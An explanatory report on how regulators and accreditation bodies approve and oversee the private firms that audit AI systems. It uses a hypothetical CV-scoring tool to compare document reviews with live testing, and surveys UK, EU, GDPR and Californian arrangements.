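# Supervising AI auditors: who approves them, and whether their audits test systems in use

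## Who checks an AI system, and who checks the checker?

AI auditing means checking an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated requirements so that people who cannot check for themselves can rely on the result. Private firms do much of this work. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which includes auditing, and estimated that the market contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024.

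Governments have started to pass laws about such firms. In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills, according to CIO Dive. One covers how outside organisations may assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. A public authority that relies on private auditors has to tell good auditing from bad without redoing every audit. The authority that does this, or a body acting for it, is the auditors' supervisor, and it need not audit any AI system itself.

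Suppose a software company sells a tool that compares job applicants' CVs with the job description and gives each one a score from 0 to 100. The company is the provider, because it develops the system and sells it under its own name. Several hundred employers buy the tool, and each of them is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. One employer interviews everybody who scores above 60. Another sets the bar at 85 and switches on a filter for long gaps in employment. A third has connected the tool to an old database that cuts off every CV after the second page. The provider also releases a new version every few weeks. Applicants encounter the tool's deployed behaviour, meaning what it does in use, with its live version, settings, data, connected tools and users. This behaviour can differ a good deal between employers who bought the same product.

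### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary predates AI auditing and was developed for manufactured goods. The reference text is *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard that the international bodies ISO and IEC publish jointly. Conformity assessment means showing whether a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements, by testing, inspection, audit or certification.

Assessment of an AI system takes three forms, depending on who does it. In first-party assessment, the provider tests its own product or hires a consultant who works under its control. In second-party assessment, the tester has a user's interest in the product, as when an employer tries out a CV tool before buying it. ISO/IEC also puts regulators who act for consumers in this group. In third-party assessment, the tester is a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user interest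 in the product. Outsiders tend to give internal audits less credit, partly because firms carry them out in different ways and rarely publish what they find, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025).

ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and lists impartiality, meaning freedom from bias or conflicts of interest, as a separate property. An audit firm that the provider picked and pays can therefore be independent in this sense and still have a reason to please the provider.

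People use the terms evaluation, inspection, audit and certification loosely, but the differences matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for anything that measures or describes properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. Measuring the gap between men's and women's average scores, for example, is an evaluation even without a pass mark. Inspection means examining something and deciding whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, on professional judgement, to general ones. Auditing means gathering relevant information and judging objectively how far requirements set beforehand have been met. Certification comes at the end, when a third party declares, based on a decision about the evidence, that the requirements are met. The declaration by itself carries no legal guarantee.

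An audit scheme is the full set of rules for one kind of audit: what the auditor examines, against which criteria, by what method, and what the result allows the audited firm to claim. Schemes vary widely because the definition of an audit is broad. An audit can examine a product or a management system, meaning how an organisation runs its processes. If the provider of the CV tool held a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, an employer would learn that the provider manages its AI work in an orderly way, but not how the tool ranks a nurse returning to work after two years at home.

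### The chain of trust

The usual answer to the question of who checks the checker is another checker, one level up. The levels run like this:

public authority → accreditation body → assessment body → provider → system in use

The assessment body (in full, conformity assessment body) is the organisation that tests, inspects, audits or certifies. Accreditation is a formal finding that such a body is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. The EU's legal definition, given in *Accreditation*, a glossary page from the EU's railway agency (ERA), ties the finding to "a specific conformity assessment activity", so a laboratory's accreditation for testing toys does not cover testing hiring software.

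Somebody then has to vouch for the accreditation body. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), a member state should have no more than one such body, which exercises public authority whatever its legal form and does no commercial assessment work. The reasoning was that accreditation bodies competing for customers would turn approval into a commercial product, which would not fit their role as "the last level of control in the conformity assessment chain". Member states monitor their own accreditation bodies, and the bodies evaluate one another. Internationally, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), which combined the work of two older associations in January 2026, runs a mutual recognition arrangement.

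A member state can also evaluate an assessment body itself, as long as it shows the other member states its evidence. Under the EU's AI Act, a "notifying authority" is the national authority that sets up the procedures for assessing, designating and monitoring these bodies. An assessment body becomes a "notified body" when a member state designates it to carry out assessments under EU law and reports it to the Commission.

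Approval starts with the public authority, which knows the least about the CV tool. The authority can read the accreditation body's rules and the reports of that body's peers, but it will seldom see how any single approval went. The accreditation body can examine an audit firm's staff and procedures and conclude that the firm is able to do a good audit, but not that any particular audit was good. The audit firm gets closer to the tool, though it largely knows only what the provider let it see, such as a particular version, a test environment and a folder of documents. The provider knows its own code and training data but may not know that one customer's database cuts off the second page of each CV. That customer could notice, but it can't inspect the model and may never have compared the applicants it rejected with those it kept.

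The chain has gaps for AI too. When the UK government surveyed the country's market in September 2025, none of the certificates of competence in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. UKAS was still piloting accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems.

### Why such a market may need supervision

The provider usually chooses and pays the audit firm. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a 2026 AI Frontiers essay on proposals to license private verifiers of the most advanced AI, objects mainly that this payment gives the verifier a motive that might conflict with high safety standards. Brundage and colleagues report that when AI developers let outsiders see non-public information, they typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can also substantially affect an assessment's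 timing, scope and publication.

This would matter less if readers could tell a careful audit from a careless one. Mostly they cannot. The UK government called the quality of what its assurance market sells "currently unclear", and cited research suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. (That figure concerns tools and not audits, so it is only a hint.)

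Together, these two facts give a lenient auditor an advantage. For example, two firms might bid to audit the CV tool, one that wants a month inside employers' live systems and fails a quarter of its clients, and another that wants a week with the documents and has never failed anybody. If employers treat the two certificates alike, the provider has a strong reason to hire the lenient firm, and the strict one must relax its standards or lose the work. Concern for reputation discourages leniency, because an audit firm's certificates are worth little after a scandal, but somebody has to uncover the scandal first. Judging how strong the incentive to be lenient is in practice requires evidence from industries with a longer history of audits.

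In interviews for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), the DRCF, a group of UK regulators, learned that many assurance firms also sell remedies for the weaknesses they find, which gives them a second income from the same client. Many of the firms also named reputation as their customers' main reason for buying assurance. A customer who buys for reputation needs a certificate that other people believe, but not necessarily a strict one.

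Congress faced this problem earlier with company accounts, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, describes the board as a non-profit corporation that registers the accounting firms auditing public companies, inspects their work and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's rules, standards and budget. NTIA judged the arrangement relatively effective, though open to criticism. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for advanced AI. The analogy is imperfect because financial auditors work from accounting rules that a recognised body maintains, while technical standards for AI are still being developed. A supervisor of AI auditors would therefore often have to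 judge work without any agreement on what good work looks like.

A lack of supervision can also hold back the audits themselves. In July 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) reviewed several bills that had at some stage required independent AI audits, and found that no such requirement had yet become law. As a possible explanation, it pointed to arguments that industry groups had made against a separate bill, AB 1405, which sets up the state register of AI auditors. The groups had called the audit ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and complained that no robust framework governed auditors' professional conduct. The committee agreed, and concluded that the main obstacle, more than any lack of interest, was the lack of a framework for who may audit, by what standards, and how to secure their independence. The industry groups had a motive to find obstacles,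 but Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, which argues for outside assurance, recommends similar measures: regular checks of competence, public registers, complaints and whistleblower channels, and published disciplinary outcomes.

### The case for waiting

The objections are mostly about timing. In August 2026 the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, opposed SB 813, one of the two Californian bills, arguing that state designation of auditors would risk "prematurely privileging particular methodologies" while methods are still developing. The alliance has an interest in the outcome, since its members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Workday, whose products an auditor might examine, and EY, which sells audits. It also complained that the bill required no minimum experience and no independent validation of an applicant's methods, a call for stricter requirements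 that is somewhat at odds with its worry about fixing methods too soon. The alliance proposes building on international standards and accreditation instead of creating a separate Californian regime.

The UK government came to a similar view from a different position, since it wants the assurance market to grow. It considered certifying audit processes and accrediting audit firms, and found both promising, but decided that the market was not mature enough for either to reach its potential. A certificate covers a fixed method, so a firm that has paid for one will find it harder to switch to a better method later. Certification may also suggest a consensus on methods that does not exist. Cost also kept many firms out of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval took six months to a year on average. A fixed cost like this is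 hardest on small firms, so it protects the large firms already in the market from competition.

How much these worries matter depends on what the supervisor fixes in advance. If a state prescribes one measure of bias in 2026, auditors may well still be computing it in 2030 for systems it no longer fits. In a back-check, the supervisor or a second auditor repeats part of a finished audit to see whether the result holds. This carries less of that risk because nobody has to choose one approved method for the whole market beforehand. Waiting also has risks, because employers keep relying on unchecked audits when they buy CV tools.

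### Two audits of the same tool

Suppose two competent, honest auditors examine the CV tool. One reads the provider's policies on bias, its complaints log and its risk file, a written record of what could go wrong and what the provider did about it. She finds that a named manager is responsible for fairness and that staff test every release before it ships.

The other auditor sends test applications through a live installation at one of the employers. He writes 200 pairs of CVs, identical except that one CV in each pair shows a two-year career break, and finds that the CVs with the break score three points lower on average. Whether three points matter depends on the employer's cutoff score. Hardly anyone loses an interview at a cutoff of 60, which nearly all his CVs clear, but many do at 85, where the scores cluster. If the employer has switched on the filter for employment gaps, it removes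 every CV with a break before a recruiter sees it, whatever its score. The risk file doesn't record this, because the filter is a setting the employer chose.

An auditor who reads documents learns things that test CVs cannot show, such as where the training data came from and whether anybody acts on complaints. A test result applies only to the installation, the version and the kind of difference between applicants that were tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

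Firms sell both kinds of audit. Smaller and less experienced firms often provide what the DRCF calls a hands-off governance audit. Larger firms are more likely to offer full technical audits, but they may lack expertise in niches such as recruitment algorithms. According to *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored SB 813, other firms bring in domain experts such as hiring managers to judge whether a system would perform reliably in their field. Testing a live installation is harder to arrange. Assurance firms told the DRCF that they struggle to get access to clients' systems, especially when the client bought the AI from another company, as an employer with a CV tool has. Some get around this by having access rights written into the purchase contract.

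Either kind of audit can end in a certificate, and unless the audit scheme requires more detail, an employer may not be able to tell from the certificate which kind was done. A supervisor therefore needs to check both whether the auditor is fit to audit and whether the audit tested the running system. An accredited firm can do excellent work but review only documents, and people with no approval have found real faults in systems in use. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, ordinary Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company later confirmed this.

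## What can a regulator approve: people, methods, firms or whole schemes?

Suppose a regulator wants employers to be able to rely on work like that of the auditor who sent 200 pairs of CVs through an employer's live installation. It could approve the auditor, the paired-CV method he used, the firm that employs him, or the scheme whose rules set what he had to test and report. People call nearly all of these "certification", and they also use the word for approving AI products. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for two research and advocacy groups, the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) in the US, cites a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need a certificate before they go on sale. Many people already assume more checking than takes place, so it matters what a given approval covers.

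### What each approval guarantees

An individual credential is evidence of what a person knows and, if it comes with a code of conduct, gives clients a way to complain. The UK government distinguishes professional certification, through which people develop expertise in a subject, from professional registration, in which a regulated industry authority assesses the skills and experience they already have. The credential stays with auditors when they change employers, but it does not affect how many days a firm allows for an audit or whether a partner who wants to keep the client softens the auditor's report.

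Certifying an audit method means approving a procedure, such as a bias audit or a performance test. For the paired-CV test, the approver would check that a second auditor following the same instructions would find about the same gap. Employers could then compare two tools tested in the same way. But unless the method requires a live installation, an auditor could run the test in the provider's test environment.

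Accreditation applies to the firm as a whole, including the combined skills of its staff, and is only as demanding as the standard or scheme for which the firm holds it. (A register of auditors, such as the one California is creating, can list firms without judging their competence at all.)

Recognizing a scheme is the broadest approval a regulator can give, because the scheme's rules can specify who may audit, which methods they must use and what the resulting certificate means. Recognition doesn't guarantee that a particular auditor followed the rules, so auditors' work still has to be checked.

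### Examining a scheme

Suppose a group of audit firms asks a regulator to recognise a scheme for auditing hiring tools. The regulator would probably start with the scheme's scope. It might cover the provider's model as shipped, or the tool as one employer has set it up, with its own cutoff, filters and database. If it covers only the shipped model, an employer that has switched on a filter for employment gaps could display a certificate for a configuration it doesn't use. The scope should specify the versions, settings and uses that the certificate covers.

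The criteria need to be precise enough for two auditors to reach the same verdict. "The provider manages bias appropriately" is too vague. A more precise criterion might require that applicants with a career break clear the employer's cutoff score at no less than four-fifths of the rate for comparable applicants without one. US regulators have long used four-fifths as a rule of thumb for discrimination in hiring. If 95% of applicants with a break clear a cutoff of 60, against 97% of the others, the ratio is 0.98 and the tool passes. At a cutoff of 85, the rates might be 30% and 45%, giving a ratio of 0.67, and the same tool fails. The scheme therefore also needs to specify whose cutoff the auditor should use.

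The scheme also has to specify which tests are compulsory. If auditors can choose between interviewing the provider's staff and running test CVs through the system, most will probably choose interviews because they are cheaper.

No auditor can visit several hundred employers, so the scheme needs a sampling rule for both installations and CVs. A provider that picks the installations has an incentive to choose its best-run customers. The number of CVs determines how small a gap the test can detect. Suppose the score differences within pairs of CVs have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 200 pairs, the standard error of the average gap is 10/√200, or about 0.7 points, so a three-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 pairs, the standard error is 2.2 points, and the same gap could easily be noise.

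The reporting rules determine how much of this reaches an employer. A useful certificate would list the version, settings and installations tested, the dates, and whether the auditor ran the tool or only read about it. Finally, the regulator would look at the conditions for withdrawal. A certificate might lapse after a fixed term or a major update, or when a provider refuses access. It also matters who can withdraw it, because an audit firm that cancels a client's certificate may lose the client.

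### The precedent in data protection law

European data protection authorities already approve schemes in roughly this way. Under Article 42 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, a company can choose to have its handling of personal data certified. The certifier uses criteria that a national data protection authority has approved. For a seal that is valid across the EU, the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, approves the criteria.

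Under Article 43 of the GDPR, either the data protection authority or the national accreditation body accredits certifiers. The accreditation body must apply an international standard for certifiers of products, processes and services, together with extra requirements from the data protection authority. Accreditation lasts at most five years. The GDPR thus combines approval of the criteria with approval of the firm.

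Several of its other rules would carry over to AI. The applicant must give the certifier all the information and access the certification requires, which would help auditors who now have to negotiate for them. A certificate lasts at most three years. The certifier must tell the authority why it granted or withdrew a certificate, and the authority can order a withdrawal itself. A certified company remains fully responsible for complying with the law.

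This model suits AI audits less well in other ways. Three years is a long time for a CV tool with a new release every few weeks. Data protection authorities can base their criteria on detailed legal duties, but the UK has no general AI law that could serve the same purpose. Neither article requires a live test, so an authority could approve criteria that an auditor can check largely from documents.

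### Why the UK started with people

In its September 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, the UK government compared credentials for individuals, certification of audit methods and accreditation of firms. It did not include recognition of whole schemes in the comparison, and it put certification of AI products out of scope.

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counts 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, but only 84 of them are specialists. The rest are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified businesses and 33 companies that adopt AI and do assurance in-house. Most of the specialists are small, and together they contribute about £360 million of the market's £1.01 billion. The roadmap also gives a count of 161 UK-based assurance firms, without explaining the difference.

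The forecasts are even rougher. DSIT projected a market of £6.53 billion by 2035 if recent growth continued, and ten months later the roadmap put the potential at more than £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption came down. Neither figure is much of a guide to how many competent auditors a supervisor could find today.

The UK government named four obstacles: uncertain quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information and too little innovation. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train their auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. Auditors may need anything from a few documents to full access to a model's inner workings, but clients worry about trade secrets and often don't know what auditors need. Innovation suffers because auditors see little of how developers build their systems and firms have little market incentive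 to pay for new methods.

Certifying audit methods would make audits more consistent and, since the underlying standards are international, help British firms sell abroad. But certification would add costs, could fix methods too early, and would be difficult because audit firms combine several processes differently for each client. Accrediting firms would give them a mark of credibility and a place in UKAS's public directory. But few standards exist to accredit firms against, and their services vary so much that common requirements would be hard to write. The government thought the most feasible near-term version might be accredited certification of an audit firm's own management system. This wouldn't show whether the firm's audits find faults.

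It chose to start with professionalisation, meaning credentials for individuals, with accompanying training and a code of ethics. It argued that qualified staff would help firms demonstrate quality and win customers, and that demand for such credentials was rising. The UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for cybersecurity staff, offered a model. But it thought it was too early to set up a regulated body and a professional standard, and planned a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework first. Certification or registration would come later, possibly beginning with auditors, because auditing is more mature than the rest of the market.

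This order makes some sense because a credential requires agreement on what auditors should know, which ought to be easier to reach than agreement on how a fair CV tool scores applicants. But better qualifications don't give an auditor any more right to access an employer's system. The government planned only to map what information auditors need, as a basis for guidelines, and to explore later how to put those guidelines into practice.

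### What practitioners think of credentials

Agreement on what auditors should know may be further off than the roadmap's order implies. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who audit or evaluate AI, work on technical standards, or train and certify auditors. Nearly all saw benefits in some form of accreditation and certification. They also agreed that the work requires technical knowledge, an understanding of law and policy, and risk management experience. But when asked what this meant in practice, they gave such different answers that Groves and colleagues found no coherent set of activities that could be called AI assurance.

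The interviewees generally doubted that one person could have deep expertise in all three areas, and preferred teams of specialists. This complicates a policy that starts by approving individuals. A lawyer and a statistician might each deserve a credential, but neither could audit the CV tool alone. Somebody would still have to check that the firm assigns both to the audit, and accreditation of firms can include that check.

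The interviewees had other doubts about credentials:

- Clients often can't tell a demanding credential from a decorative one, so it may not help them choose an auditor.
- Experienced auditors who already have plenty of work may not bother to apply. A credential could then become a sign of inexperience.
- Skills date quickly. One interviewee thought that evaluating AI agents, systems that act with some autonomy, was "80% non-overlapping" with evaluating existing generative models.
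- Somebody with a general credential may feel qualified to audit in finance or healthcare, and miss risks that a specialist would catch.

Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different skills and sectors, which would help with the last two problems. They also conclude that any certification scheme needs a way to deal with malpractice. Two interviewees suggested that regulators could act against people or firms that violate professional norms.

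There is no agreement on who should award the credentials, partly because many interviewees proposed their own organisations. Interviews with fifteen people, most with a stake in the industry's growth, are a weak basis for policy, and Groves and colleagues call their own evidence partial. Still, the interviewees' doubts about credentials deserve more weight than their enthusiasm, because people who stand to gain from credentials have little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks.

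### What the UK had delivered by late 2026

The consortium set up to build the profession started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium, whose other members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Its initial term is one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS has its own interest in this work, because it wants the government to require AI practitioners to register professionally, ideally with chartered status, which BCS awards to IT professionals.

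According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium's first-year output should include a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements on access to information. Certification of auditors is a later step. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK, the technology trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group, describes auditing as the likely place to begin.

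techUK's *One year on* (2026), an announcement for a meeting in late September, reported that work on the code, the framework and the map of information needs was still "underway", and that the sector had neither an agreed competency framework nor a professional body to uphold standards. Two months later, Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026), also published by techUK, called delivery of the roadmap "well underway" but named no finished code or framework. The consortium isn't late, since its one-year term began in June. But fifteen months after the roadmap, an employer choosing an auditor for a CV tool had no new credential to look for.

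Work on measurement has moved faster. Under the roadmap, an £11 million fund would support new assurance methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In January the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement as a "cornerstone" of the fund, under the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute. Greenberg, in *UK Launches New Centre for AI Measurement*, put the government's backing at £10.5 million. If that money comes out of the fund, only about £0.5 million remains for others, unless the centre passes some on. Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, lists a contract awarded directly to NPL, with estimated dates from April 2026 to March 2030.

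Keir Starmer's government, which published the roadmap, has since been replaced, but the work has so far continued. The programme in NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, for an event on 10 November, included an official from the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science & Trade and a video address by Kanishka Narayan, who had launched the consortium as AI minister in June. The centre plans to work on defining what a test measures and how uncertain the result is. A regulator would have to settle both questions before approving an audit method, so the centre may eventually do more for method certification than for the profession the government put first.

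### Are the standards too immature for accreditation?

The UK government held back on accreditation mainly because there were too few standards. Whether that is a good reason depends on the kind of standard.

Standards for how an auditor should work already exist. ISAE 3000 is an established international standard for assurance work, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers bodies that certify AI management systems. Esther Mallowah of ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, argued in ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that auditors can apply ISAE 3000 to AI, though she thought it debatable whether that would be enough. Accountants would gain work if she is right. An accreditation body could already use such standards to check whether an audit firm is impartial, keeps proper records and employs suitable people.

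The field mostly lacks agreement on the result a system should achieve. ISAE 3000 doesn't contain a pass mark for a CV tool, so the auditor has to find one elsewhere. Accreditation adds little when the criteria are loose. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could satisfy parts of the management system standard ISO/IEC 42001 "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". Two accredited firms could both apply such a clause correctly and certify companies of very different quality.

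One argument for starting accreditation while standards are still immature is that it helps them mature. Firms that want accreditation need a standard to be assessed against, so they have a reason to help write one. Assessors who visit many firms can also see where auditors interpret the same clause differently. An interviewee in *Going pro?* argued similarly for making annual audits compulsory from 2027, saying a fixed date would give the industry a couple of years to prepare.

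The GDPR offers some support for this. Its approval process existed before any criteria were approved, and scheme owners then wrote criteria to fit it. But the UK's data protection regulator did not approve its first criteria until 2021, and the first EU-wide seal followed in 2022, more than four years after the law took effect. The scheme owners also had legal duties to build on, whereas anyone writing a British scheme for CV tools would have to piece such duties together from equality and data protection law.

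New York City's Local Law 144 shows the risk of fixing a criterion early. The law requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and prescribes one measure, the impact ratio, which, like the four-fifths criterion, compares selection rates between groups. An interviewee objected that the measure ignores accuracy, so a tool that scored everyone at random could do well on it. Some interviewees considered the law a useful step towards making audits normal. Others feared that even short-term use of weak standards would turn audits into symbolic compliance and damage the profession's credibility.

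The case for waiting is therefore strongest for pass marks and weak for rules on auditors' conduct. A regulator could accredit firms for impartiality and competence now, and recognise schemes for short terms, with a duty to revise the criteria when back-checks find disagreements. No one has tested whether this would improve AI standards, but UKAS could use its pilot for firms that certify AI management systems to find out. It could ask two of the firms to assess the same company separately, then publish the clauses on which they disagreed.

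## What does an accreditation body examine before it approves an auditor?

An accreditation body examines an audit firm and a sample of its work, but not the AI systems that the firm audits. Accreditation bodies follow a common standard, ISO/IEC 17011, so the steps are similar across countries. UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021) describes the British version.

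### From application to decision

The firm first specifies the activities for which it wants accreditation, known as its scope. An auditor of CV tools might apply to certify AI management systems, or to test whether hiring software produces different results for different groups of applicants. UKAS then judges the firm's competence only in the activities it specified. The firm also submits a description of its own management system, technical documents and a signed agreement. If UKAS has never accredited that type of activity, it may have to set up a development project, which adds cost and time. A firm with a new method for testing hiring software would probably need such a project, while a certifier of management systems can follow an established route.

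UKAS picks a team for each assessment. The lead assessor, normally a UKAS employee, usually examines the firm's management system, and technical assessors judge its specialist competence. The team can include a lay assessor, who represents the people affected, such as patients in healthcare. For hiring tools, the lay assessor could be a recent job applicant.

The team reviews documents before it visits. It would want to know how the firm assigns auditors, decides how long an audit needs and handles conflicts of interest. At the office, the assessors hold interviews and examine records in detail. A process chart from UKAS (2022) also lists "vertical" and "horizontal" assessments. A vertical assessment follows a single job from the client's first enquiry to the certificate. For the CV tool, it might reveal that the auditor planned to test 200 pairs of CVs but tested only 20 when time ran short.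 A horizontal assessment checks one procedure, such as the choice of auditors, across many jobs.

The next step is witnessing, which ISO/IEC defines as observing an assessment body as it works. An assessor attends an audit and watches the auditor question the provider's staff or run tests. Under ISO/IEC 17011, the audit firm must arrange this on request, and where applicable its contracts must require clients to give the accreditation body's team access. If witnessing is impossible, UKAS can review the audit afterwards.

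Witnessing, in which an assessor watches the auditor at work, is usually the closest the accreditation body gets to the CV tool, but the assessor sees only what the audit covers. If the audit consists of interviews and a review of the risk file, the assessor does not see the tool being tested. The auditor also knows it is being watched, which may affect how it conducts the audit.

The sample is also small. Suppose a firm carries out 200 audits a year and is careless in one out of ten. An accreditation body that witnesses four of them, chosen at random, has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of seeing no careless audit. If carelessness shows in the files, reviewing the files of 30 audits works better, because the chance of missing every careless one falls to about 4% (0.9³⁰).

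The assessors record each clear breach of the standard as a mandatory finding, which the firm must fix before they recommend accreditation. According to UKAS's *The Accreditation Decision-Making Process*, an independent decision-maker then checks whether the records support the recommendation and how well the assessors sampled the scope.

If UKAS grants accreditation, it publishes a schedule that defines what the accreditation covers. An employer who wants to know what an auditor's accreditation means should read the schedule first, because certifiers of management systems and certifiers of products use the same logo. ISO/IEC 17011 forbids accredited firms to imply that the accreditation body has approved a product.

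### Keeping accreditation and losing it

UKAS makes its first surveillance visit six months after approving a firm, according to its *Gain accreditation*. It then visits every year and carries out a full reassessment in the fourth year. It can add visits to investigate a complaint or check that the firm has fixed a weakness, and it can come with little or no notice. The firm must report significant changes, including changes in key personnel. If a small audit firm loses its only statistician, its accreditation for testing CV tools may no longer be justified.

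An accreditation body has three sanctions under ISO/IEC 17011. Suspension temporarily restricts all or part of an audit firm's scope of accreditation, reduction cancels part of it, and withdrawal cancels all of it. The firm then has to tell its affected clients without undue delay. For the CV tool, the client is the provider, and the several hundred employers who relied on the certificate are the provider's customers. They may not learn of the sanction unless the provider tells them or they look up the auditor.

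Audit firms pay fees to the accreditation body that assesses them, which creates the same kind of conflict of interest as companies paying their own auditors. The conflict is milder because accreditation bodies normally don't distribute profits and, in the EU, don't compete for customers.

### Who examines the accreditation body?

Accreditation bodies evaluate one another. In Europe they do this through European Accreditation (EA), an association with 47 members, 44 of which have signed an agreement to recognise one another's accreditations. Evaluators from other members examine each signatory, and an EA council then decides on its status. The *EA Report to Global ACI & Regions* (2026) lists 21 such evaluations for 2026, of which evaluators had carried out 12 by the end of June. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, remains a signatory. Global Accreditation Cooperation, the worldwide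 body, is due to re-evaluate EA itself in the second half of 2026.

An accreditation body's recognition covers particular activities. In the first half of 2026, for instance, Malta's accreditation body kept its status for calibration, testing and inspection, while Algeria's gained recognition for the certification of management systems. Recognition helps an audit firm because customers abroad can rely on its accreditation without a second one from their own country.

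Peer evaluators have a reason to be lenient, since the colleagues they judge this year may judge them later. But they also have a reason to be strict, because once countries accept each other's accreditations, one lax body devalues everyone's. It is hard to tell which motive is stronger. European Accreditation's list of new and remaining signatories doesn't show how often evaluators find serious faults.

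The agreement groups AI certification into a broad field, "management system certification", which also covers certificates for quality management and information security. Evaluators could therefore confirm a body's competence in the whole field after looking mainly at the other certificates. In July 2026 EA adopted guidance on how evaluators should review files, and they could use such reviews to deliberately select AI cases.

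### Four standards for assessment bodies

What an accreditation proves depends mostly on the standard it is based on. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 technical report by the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, sorts these standards into levels. ISO/IEC 17011 sets rules for the accreditation body. Standards such as 17021-1 and 17065 set rules for the assessment body, and more specialised ones such as 42006 add rules for a particular field. The last level contains the requirements that the audited company, product or person has to meet.

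An assessment body might hold accreditation under any of four main standards:

| Standard | Kind of body | What it could do with the CV tool | What the accreditation leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifier of management systems | Check that the provider tests each release and acts on complaints | Whether the body can judge the tool itself |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifier of products, processes and services | Decide whether the tool meets stated requirements, using tests and inspections | Whether the requirements are strict enough |
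| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection body | Examine one employer's installation and judge whether it conforms | Whether the body can audit the provider's management system |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing or calibration laboratory | Run the 200 pairs of CVs and report the gap in scores | Whether the tool deserves a certificate |

The auditor who sent paired CVs through an employer's system did a laboratory's work, and the auditor who read policies and complaints did a management system certifier's. A product certifier has to draw on both kinds of work. ISO/IEC 17065 requires any testing to meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025, and any inspection to meet those of ISO/IEC 17020.

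### Why European accreditors prefer the product standard

EU product laws generally don't specify which of these standards an assessment body must meet. Countries used to choose for themselves. According to European Accreditation's *EA Accreditation for Notification (AfN) Project* (2026), this led to accreditations that may not be comparable, doubts about competence, and unfair competition between bodies that face different costs. EA therefore asked experts from its member bodies to pick one "preferred standard" for each law and procedure.

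For the AI Act, EA chose ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products. The choice applies to Annex VII, the procedure in which a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system (QMS) and the AI system's technical documentation. EA reasons that this is "more than just a QMS audit" because assessing technical documentation is part of product certification. The CV tool would not normally go through this procedure, since the Act lets providers of hiring systems assess themselves.

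EA had already heard several objections to 17065 when it made similar choices for other products. Some members thought the inspection standard was sufficient. EA agreed that it was in a number of cases, but wanted a single standard for each procedure and thought that reviewing a design goes beyond inspection. Others preferred 17021-1 for checks on factory production. EA replied that these checks concentrate on the controls for a particular product, whereas a management system audit is broader. Others believed that 17065 left out testing, and EA pointed them to the clauses that incorporate 17025.

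The European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) chose the standard ISO/IEC 17065 for the AI Act, but this does not guarantee that a notified body will test anything. EA also names 17065 for one procedure under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and adds that "testing and inspection capability will be required". Its entry for the AI Act has no such addition, although EA's general rules can bring in requirements from other standards.

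Since April 2023, accreditation bodies have had to follow the standards preferred by European co-operation for Accreditation (EA). EA's choice is not law, and a national authority can publish a different one. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) found that neither the EU nor any member state had fixed a standard for Annex VII.

Jacobs and colleagues work for DAkkS, the German accreditation body, but write in their own name. They endorse EA's reasoning and say that a body accredited under 17021-1 "does not have the competence to assess technical systems". For the CV tool, such a body could establish that the provider runs a bias test before each release. It might also employ a statistician who could recognise a badly designed test, or notice that 20 pairs of CVs are too few to detect a three-point gap, but the accreditor would not have checked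 for those skills.

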